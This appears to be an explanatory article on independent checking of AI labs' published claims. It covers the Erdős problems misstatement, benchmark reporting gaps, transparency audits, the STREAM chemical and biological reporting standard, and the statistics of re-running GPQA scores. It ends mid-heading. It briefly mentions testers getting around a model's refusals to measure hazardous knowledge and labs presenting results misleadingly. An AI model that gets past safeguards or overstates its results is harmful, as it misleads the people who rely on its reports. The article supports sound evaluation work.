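# Independent review of AI lab results before peer review: preprints, released data and expert checks

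## How AI labs publish results before peer review

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, announce their own results. They release a new model with a blog post and a system card, a document describing the lab's tests, the risks it found and its safeguards. They publish research results as files in an online repository or as preprints, which are papers released before peer review, the process in which a journal or conference picks experts to assess a paper before accepting it. Peer review happens months after publication, if at all. Until then, checking is left to anyone outside the lab who chooses to do it.

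### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician, died in 1996 and left more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a public website, marking each as open or solved. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site when he came across problem 339, which seemed to him too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial answers to about as many others.

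Sellke wrote on X that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" Erdős problems, as quoted by Olson (2025) in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems site, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", a reply that Futurism's *Do the Math* also carried. He explained that the model had found existing papers that solved the problems, which he had not known about. His site carries a disclaimer that the "open" label reflects his current belief and that the literature may already contain a solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, head of rival lab Google DeepMind, called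 the affair embarrassing.

A month later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published the details in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Weil, Sawhney and Sellke were among the co-authors. For each problem, they had given the model a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution, whatever the website said. Finding the solutions was a real achievement, though not the one Weil's post had described, because the searches were hard. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have held the answer. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier German article, which GPT-5 translated for them.

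### Correct, obtained as described, and meaning what the lab says

Anyone reviewing an announced result has to find out whether it is correct, whether the lab obtained it as described, and whether the lab has interpreted it correctly.

The ten solutions were largely correct, and Bubeck and colleagues found the model's references generally accurate and easy to check by hand. But the model had looked the solutions up, and someone who reads that a model has found solutions to unsolved problems will suppose that it worked out the proofs itself. Checking the proofs carefully would not have exposed this, because a valid proof reads the same whether the model devised it or copied it. Bloom was able to spot the problem because he knew what his own labels meant.

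What a result means is a separate question from how it was obtained. If GPT-5 had written all ten proofs itself without internet access, the account of how it got them would have been true, but "previously unsolved" would still have been false. Something similar happened on Christmas morning of the same year, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to get a proof for problem 333. Barreto posted it as, to their knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question himself. The correction disproved the claim to be first but did not affect the proof or the account of how they had got it.

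Sometimes users cannot tell how a model arrived at its answer. Bubeck and colleagues describe a case in which Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had puzzled them for years. After several faulty arguments, the model gave them an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier, and concluded that GPT-5 had reproduced his argument without identifying its source. Even an honest report of the conversation, with every prompt included, would have misled readers about where the proof came from.

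The literature search did lead to one new result, which Weil's post did not highlight. Sawhney and Sellke settled problem 848 using an idea from GPT-5 and suggestions that three commenters had left on Bloom's site.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes a way to check claims about what a model can do by writing down exactly what the lab claims and what it tested, then seeing whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions. A high GPQA score is evidence that a model can answer such questions. Companies have used scores of this kind to claim graduate-level reasoning, but that is an abstract quality that no single test measures directly, so the claim can be unsupported even when the score is accurate.

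### Who controls each step

A lab usually first announces a result on social media or its blog, and it alone decides the wording and date. The supporting document comes at the same time or soon after. For a new model, this is the system card, which the lab also writes. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report on their websites no later than the day they make a new model available to others, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The developer still writes the report, and analysts for the California Assembly described the bill as very light-touch.

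A lab may publish research results by uploading a paper to a preprint server, or by putting manuscripts, code and data in a repository such as GitHub, where nobody screens them for correctness. Outsiders can reject a result or require changes only if the lab chooses to submit it to a journal or conference.

Labs can release different results in different ways, as OpenAI did when it announced three sets of results on 26 October 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the arrangement. OpenAI posted the mathematics publicly on GitHub. It also made public the computer science, a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast certain problems can be solved, and asked a group of outside experts to explain it. It held back the physics and gave it to a group led by the physicist David Gross. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics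 Slop* quotes OpenAI's account that its models had written the first of the physics proofs on 9 September and that it had waited for a computer check of that proof to finish. The post complained that outsiders had only a press release and could not tell from it exactly what OpenAI had proved.

OpenAI chose these routes after criticism. A month earlier it had released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that critics accused it of bypassing academic peer review. The company's own mathematical advisers objected to the new arrangement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, they recommended that AI companies stop picking individuals for early access, because a hand-picked group lends its reputation to the result and may not be a fair sample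 of the field. They wanted the material in scientific repositories open to anyone.

Preprint servers screen the papers they post, but this screening is not peer review. arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators who are experts in their subjects. They check that a paper is in the right category and looks like scholarly work. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's own description of the job, calls these "quick checks". If a moderator sees nothing wrong, they take no action and the paper goes online. Moderators can reject a submission that contains falsified material or no original research, but they do not re-run experiments or check proofs line by line, and they cannot send the authors comments.

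arXiv drew a line of its own in October 2025. Its computer science section was receiving a flood of survey articles and opinion papers, many of them written with AI, and The Decoder reported that it would now take such papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. The rule does not cover ordinary research papers. A lab's report on its own model still needs to pass only the quick check.

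### Why nobody waits

Journals publish more slowly than labs replace their models. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured how old the newest model in each of 40 studies testing AI models was on the day the study appeared. The median age was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so the figures describe only that sample, but the gap is wide. A lab that waited for a journal to accept a benchmark score before releasing it would often be reporting on a model it had already replaced.

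Mathematical proofs do not go out of date like this, but labs hurry to publish them because of competition. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a blog post that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The next day, Wright (2026) described a scientific arms race in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*. Reviewers are also in short supply. According to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), main-track submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers to assess them. Some labs never submit their results for review. For this reason, *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of research on using language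 models to work with charts, considered preprints, though it included only three of the 78 it found.

People outside the labs also act on results before peer review. Investors sold US technology shares in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a preprint. The reviewed version came out in *Nature* that September, by which time users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, appeared on 20 May 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems.

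Governments also receive a good deal of unreviewed work. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies about AI. Of the citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints. The comments cited 921 different preprints, and 401 of those have since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the rest will follow, since the recent ones have had little time. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

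### Four kinds of result

How an outsider checks a result depends on the kind of result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score can change with the prompts, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts the lab allowed. A score can therefore hardly be judged correct or incorrect without an account of how the lab got it, and a checker also needs the questions and access to the model.

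A mathematical proof contains the evidence for its result. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but anyone with the training can read the proof, and a computer can check each step once someone has translated it into a formal language. The proof does not show whether the model worked without human help.

Fully checking a laboratory or clinical finding means going back to the cells, patients or materials it describes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the announcement's contested reception. Other biologists can look for the pattern in the same sequences, but learning what it does in a living cell takes experiments.

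A safety claim is usually a claim that something will not happen, such as that a model will not help with a weapon or that its safeguards will hold against an attacker. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but passing many tests only makes it more plausible. The evidence may also contain the instructions that the safeguards are meant to block, so labs sometimes show it to a few reviewers in confidence, and everyone else has to rely on those reviewers' conclusions.

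### Reproduction and replication

*Reproduction* means repeating the same test on the same model to see whether it gives the same result. For example, someone could send GPT-5 Pro the screenshot of problem 339 again and check whether it names the same paper. A reproduction can fail even when the original result was reported honestly. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results may depend on small details of the prompt and "can be challenging to reproduce". Reproduction is also impossible if nobody knows which version of a model the lab tested, and only seven of Iacono's 40 studies identified theirs precisely.

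*Replication* means testing the same claim with new data or a new experiment. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The model found forgotten solutions to nine of them and solved four others. This result supports the modest claim that Weil could have made, that language models are good at finding solutions the field has lost track of. It doesn't show whether GPT-5's ten references were right.

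Replication can also give indirect evidence of how a lab got its result. After R1 came out, press reports said that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training it on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it did not publish the training data that might have settled the question. Other labs tried DeepSeek's method, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers instead of showing it worked examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and one of the referees, thinks their attempts show that the method is probably good enough without any copying, but could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had done none.

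## What a published result must include to be checkable

To check a benchmark score, an outsider needs the lab to provide the exact model version, the tasks, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts it got, the grading rule, the raw outputs, the sample size with a measure of uncertainty, and the claim the score is meant to support. Releases of AI-written mathematics need different rules.

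### What goes wrong when an item is missing

Labs sometimes change a model without renaming it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of AI test results in which the same model may appear as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4. Only gpt-4-0613 identifies a dated release. Without that date, someone who repeats the test and gets a different score cannot tell whether the lab made a mistake or the model changed.

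The description of the model version must also state which safeguards were switched on. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will do badly on a test of pathogen knowledge. If the lab publishes only that score, the model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around the refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists this as one way selective reporting can mislead.

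Benchmark names can be ambiguous too. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to an accuracy score published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The score covers only a subcategory labelled advanced maths within a smaller set called MATH-500. A rival's score on the full MATH benchmark would not be comparable, although both companies could truthfully write "MATH". Labs also alter benchmarks. For the system card of its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one. OpenAI explained the change clearly, but not every lab does.

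Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model, and it includes the choice of prompts, tools and number of attempts. On one set of hacking tests that Meta had used, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. A lab that elicits badly can honestly but wrongly report that its model lacks a dangerous skill. Without the prompts and a list of tools, outsiders can't tell how hard the lab tried.

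The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, and the lab gives it ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any one succeeds, its expected score rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Google DeepMind once reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

A grading rule shows the checker what counted as a right answer and who decided. When a second model does the grading, McCaslin and colleagues want the lab to name that model and report whether anyone compared its marks with those of human graders. A checker also needs the raw outputs to see whether the grader applied the rule properly. The outputs help explain a low score too, since a model can get zero because it answered incorrectly, refused to answer or reached a length limit before finishing.

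Sample size determines how much a score could vary by chance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. A model that got 20 of them right would score 61%, but the usual 95% interval would run from about 44% to 77%. With 1,000 questions, the margin for the same score would be about three points either way. A reader who sees only the old and new models' percentages cannot tell whether a difference between them reflects improvement or chance.

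A published result must also state the lab's claim in writing, because the method Stanford HAI proposes compares what a lab claims with what it tested. For a safety claim, the lab should state which score would have changed its conclusion. Otherwise it can interpret almost any result as reassuring.

### How many published claims pass

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's audit from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives a rough idea of how often outsiders can check AI developers' claims. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and used a six-field rubric to assess whether an outsider could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. Chaudhury rated 21% as directly verifiable. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, or no access to the material behind the claim.

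Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face (the short descriptions that developers upload with a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard benchmarks on many models. On a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that issues AI guidelines, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

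Chance in which claims were chosen could explain part of the gap between 21% and 38.1%. Thirteen claims out of 61 give a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 33%, and Mahule's interval for the larger sample is 33.5% to 42.8%. The intervals don't quite overlap, but claims from the same document tend to share faults, so the true uncertainty is wider than either interval.

The audits also measured different things. Chaudhury checked whether a claim can be verified from the released material, while Mahule could count a claim as well supported even if no outsider could reproduce the evidence. The samples also differed. HELM's staff run other people's models and publish how they did it, which probably raised Mahule's figure.

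Who did the rating may matter too. Each audit has a single named author, and neither abstract identifies the raters or reports how often they agreed. This is a gap because careful raters disagree. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people independently marked 1,300 yes-or-no items about AI companies' disclosures and differed on 138.

Neither audit measures whether a claim is true. A lab may have run an excellent test and described it badly, so every claim that failed Chaudhury's rubric could still be correct. A claim can also be easy to check but false, like Weil's post about ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

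Reuel and colleagues counted missing details instead of judging claims, which leaves less room for opinion. Their database holds 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For ordinary benchmarks, they checked only for the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, they also checked for the software around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's run. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases, and the plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

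Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. On average, the outside testers reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported 0.0%. Some of the missing settings may be due to how the database is compiled. It draws on leaderboards, automatic converters and volunteers, so it might miss a setting that a lab put in an appendix. But the low figure for outside testers suggests that leaving out settings is a general habit.

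Missing settings would matter less if several parties tested every model, because an odd score would stand out. But only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs in the database. Where different organisations had reported the same measurement, their results diverged by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues applied the 5% threshold to every group without allowing for sampling error, so some of those disagreements are noise.

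### The Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues grade companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has run annually since 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main model, from the data it bought to the way it handles misuse. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

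The average in 2024 was 58, but the two averages aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't establish the collapse described in news coverage. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Cases where a company stopped publishing something are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that prepared their own reports also fell, from 14 for the 2024 edition to seven for 2025.

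The indicators on testing are the most relevant to whether a result can be checked. Twelve of the 13 companies published scores for what their models could do. Two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts an outsider would need to reproduce those scores. Only IBM did the same for its tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader could not rule out that a model had seen the answers.

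Wan and colleagues (2026) have since published the index in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results and warned that the criteria had changed. It covers the companies' flagship models from May 2025, which the labs have long since replaced. Free Systems' *Model Cards* website covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 and presents labs' documents as trading cards so that readers can compare the evidence and spot gaps in it.

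### A standard for chemical and biological tests

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is narrower and more detailed, covering only benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives to each other, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. A three-page template shows labs how to meet them.

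The criteria for a checkable result fall into six groups. A lab should explain which threat the test concerns and give a sample question with an answer. It should state the number of questions and how it graded them. It should describe how it elicited the model's best performance, including the exact version tested and the safeguards in force. It should report the scores with their uncertainty and the number of runs. It should compare the model with human experts or explain why it can't. Finally, it should state what it concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

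Most of this matches the nine items, with two differences. McCaslin and colleagues ask for one sample answer, not the full set of outputs, so a lab could meet the standard without giving a checker enough to re-mark the test. They also ask for a human comparison, which the nine items don't include, because a score of 60% on a virology test means little to someone who doesn't know whether virologists get 20% or 90%. The standard covers only the reporting, so a lab can meet every criterion by fully describing a poor test.

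*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards all date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed that any company had published. All three researchers had helped develop STREAM. Two analysts marked most of the tests separately, and all three researchers settled the differences in meetings. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them. The cards predate STREAM, so any omissions do not mean that a lab ignored the standard.

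Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, and eight of those were met in full. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the Gemini card met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23. OpenAI's tests ranged from 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions on biological risk to 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA.

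Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no scores for human experts, while the other two labs gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others. Google DeepMind's own comparison showed only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

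All three cards lacked seven of the criteria. None had a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned the lab's conclusion. These are serious omissions in a safety case, because a sceptical reader would look first for the last two. Reed and colleagues caution that three cards from a few months are weak evidence about the industry, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed.

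### One score, rewritten

OpenAI's o3 system card shows how much a missing item can affect whether a result can be checked. One of its results, reduced to a headline, is "o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test." In this test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models have to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. The table marks which of the items needed for checking appear in that headline.

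| What a checker needs | In the sentence | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Partly given | The dated release and the safeguards in force |
| Tasks | Partly given | The edition; OpenAI used an early one with slightly different questions |
| Prompts | Missing | The instructions the model saw |
| Tools | Missing | Whether the model could search the internet, for example |
| Attempts | Missing | How many, and how OpenAI combined them |
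| Grading rule | Missing | The format; OpenAI's card specifies one correct choice per question |
| Raw outputs | Missing | The model's answers |
| Sample size and uncertainty | Missing | The number of questions and an interval around 59% |
| Claim | Missing | What 59% implies about risk |

The test format turned out to matter most. o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no better at virology. SecureBio later published its recommended format, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer instead of a single one. In that harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation before it was published, but a reader who relied on the two 59% scores would have missed a real improvement in a skill relevant to weapons.

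A version that an outsider could check might read:

> The o3 release of date D, with its biology refusals switched off, answered 59% of N questions correctly on an early edition of the Virology Capabilities Test (95% interval: L% to U%). Each question had one correct choice. The model had one attempt per question and no internet access. Expert virologists scored H% on the same questions in the same format. The prompts, grading script and all answers are in the attached files. A score above T% would have led OpenAI to raise its estimate of biological risk.

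The 59%, the early edition and the single correct choice are real. The letters and the other settings are placeholders for details that OpenAI would have to supply. The rewritten passage is roughly ten times as long as the headline, and most of the added words state facts that whoever ran the test already had. Proving that 59% is right would still take a fresh run of the test, but a second team could use the passage to set up that run.

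### Why labs leave things out

Companies give some of the reasons for leaving information out, and researchers who study their documents guess at others. One reason is lack of time. McCaslin and colleagues describe system cards as the work of many teams under commercial deadlines, and one company declined to take part in the Transparency Index because its staff were too busy to prepare a report. Lack of time is a fair excuse for not recruiting human experts or not repeating an expensive agent test ten times, but a poor one for omitting the model version or the number of attempts. Reed and colleagues point out that a lab could fill some of the gaps by copying the number of questions and the experts' scores from the benchmark's paper.

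Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold information. The prompts and software that get the most out of a model may be worth money, and rivals can copy them. Companies also face lawsuits over copyrighted material in their training data, which gives them a reason to describe that data vaguely. Neither reason applies to everything the labs withhold. A company could publish the share of test questions that appeared in its training data without publishing the data, and it could publish confidence intervals without helping competitors. Wan and colleagues also doubt that industry-wide pressures explain most of the nondisclosure, since companies facing similar pressures disclose such different amounts. IBM, which scored 95, has survived near-complete disclosure, but it sells mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do.

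Results about risk also raise a legal worry, because evidence that a lab knew of a danger could help someone who sues it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found similar concerns in a study of the forms vendors use to describe AI products to American local governments. From interviews with 19 vendors and officials and 39 completed forms, they concluded that legal risk, competition, uncertainty about how readers would interpret the answers, and the lack of any reward for detail discouraged vendors from disclosing more. Many vendors treated the form as marketing. A system card is also a company's description of a product it sells, but the vendors interviewed worked at firms with at most 200 staff, so the findings apply to the largest labs only by analogy.

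The strongest reason to withhold details is the risk of misuse. Detailed questions about a pathogen might teach a reader something dangerous, and a full account of how testers got past a model's refusals would help other people do the same. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and suggest that labs hide the sensitive words, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study of biological threats. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one sample question carries much less risk of test material leaking into training data than publishing the whole set. Publishing the number of questions, the number of runs or the model's release date carries neither risk.

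McCaslin and colleagues recommend confidential review for details that really are dangerous. The lab would show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. Reed and colleagues were willing to count a detail withheld on security grounds as reported if the lab attached such a statement. Even so, none of the three cards met the criterion on elicitation.

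## Re-running a benchmark score

An outsider who has those details can try to reproduce a benchmark score by getting access to the model version the lab tested, loading the same tasks, matching the lab's elicitation, running the test several times, grading the answers, and comparing the result with the published one. GPQA Diamond, a 198-question selection from the GPQA science test, is about the easiest benchmark to re-run. Agent tests and benchmarks with unpublished questions are much harder.

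### Where the steps fail

Many attempts to re-run a score fail because the checker can't get the model. Labs publish scores for models that no customer can use, or for settings that they don't sell. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it raised the published score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not offer commercially for Sol, and that the company was looking into restoring the lower figure. Customers therefore could not have reproduced the 11.5% score.

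The public version of a model may also differ from the one the lab tested. In 2025 Meta denied reports that its published Llama 4 scores came from an internal version of the model rather than the released one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but most testers rent one from a hosting company, and hosts don't all run models the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests leading models itself, ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts for *Why benchmarking is hard*. Some hosts cut answers off early. The setting that controls how long a model reasons did not reach Amazon's service correctly, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model got the same score there at all three reasoning levels. A tester who used only that host could have concluded that extra reasoning does not help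 the model.

Loading the tasks is simple for GPQA Diamond, whose questions are fixed. It was harder for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, when OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI could run only 477 of the problems because of trouble with the computing environment. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. An outsider who ran the full set would therefore be measuring something slightly different.

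Matching how a lab prompted and ran its model takes more work, even for a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI compared four widely used implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that they worded the instructions differently and set default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. It then tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%. For agents, the software around the model matters much more. Changing that software alone moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Using the same software for every model makes the models easy to compare but may understate what some of them can do. Using each developer's own software comes closer to what the model can do but makes the scores harder to compare.

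A short program usually grades multiple-choice answers by looking for the final letter. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get about 25%. Their low scores partly measure how well they follow formatting instructions. A second model often grades open-ended answers, so a lab and a checker that use different grading models can give the same answers different scores.

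### How much a score moves by chance

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and a test contains only a sample of the questions it might have asked. The usual measure of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), about 0.028 or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 5.6 points, so it runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw variation of that size even with the same code.

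The formula estimates how much the score would change if someone drew 198 new questions of the same kind and asked each once. A checker normally asks the same questions again, which removes part of the variation. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. It averages 80%, and because only the uncertain questions can change between runs, the standard error from run to run is about 1.6 points. Averaging 16 runs, as Epoch AI does for most models on GPQA Diamond, reduces that to about 0.4 points. Repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, since these 198 may be easier or harder for this model than others on the same subjects.

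A comparison of the lab's score with an outsider's has to allow for random error in both. For two independent results near 80%, each with a standard error of 2.8 points, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.0 points. A gap of less than about 8 points could then be due to chance. If both sides had averaged 16 runs of the model in the example, a gap of little more than one point would be surprising. Labs seldom publish enough to show which margin applies, so a cautious checker has to use the 8-point margin.

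A gap between the lab's score and the checker's is evidence of a problem if it is larger than chance would normally produce and remains after the checker has matched the version, tasks, settings and grading. If the checker doesn't know the lab's settings, a large gap shows only that something differed, and the sensible next step is to ask the lab for its prompts and logs. Small gaps can also be informative if they keep recurring, because chance should put some labs' scores above the checker's and others below. A long run of results that all favour the labs would be suspicious even if each gap were small enough to be due to chance.

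One innocent reason outsiders can get lower scores than a lab is that the lab reported its best result. OpenAI's announcement of Astra had a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". If a lab tried five equally good settings, each with an independent error of 2.8 points, the best score would average about three points above the true one. An outsider who ran one of those settings would usually get a lower score.

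Small tests need an even wider margin. The hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, has 43 problems, two of them public. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on it as 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%, within about a day. These scores equal 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the 41 private problems. At 83%, the standard error is nearly six points. The drop to 78% made Astra's lead look larger for a while, but it was a difference of four problems.

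### Eight developers' GPQA scores

Epoch AI has compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. For Mistral, which had not published a score, it used one from another tester that the company had endorsed.

| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
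| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each gap by its standard error to see whether chance could explain it. No gap was larger than one standard error, and a gap needs to be nearly two standard errors to be statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

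The test can't rule out small exaggerations. With standard errors of two to three points, only a gap of about four to six points would have stood out. Six of the seven figures that came from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If the differences were pure chance, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that developers' figures run high. It is also roughly what one would expect if labs report results from their best settings.

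The comparison covers one model per developer, so it can't show how often developers' other scores diverged. Epoch AI had found a larger gap earlier. Anthropic published a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed, but says the exact cause is hard to find because published results often omit the prompt and temperature.

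GPQA Diamond is also the kind of test where a lab would be least likely to get away with inflating its score, because the questions have fixed answers, the code is simple, and many outsiders run it. Very few people could check a score on FrontierMath.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

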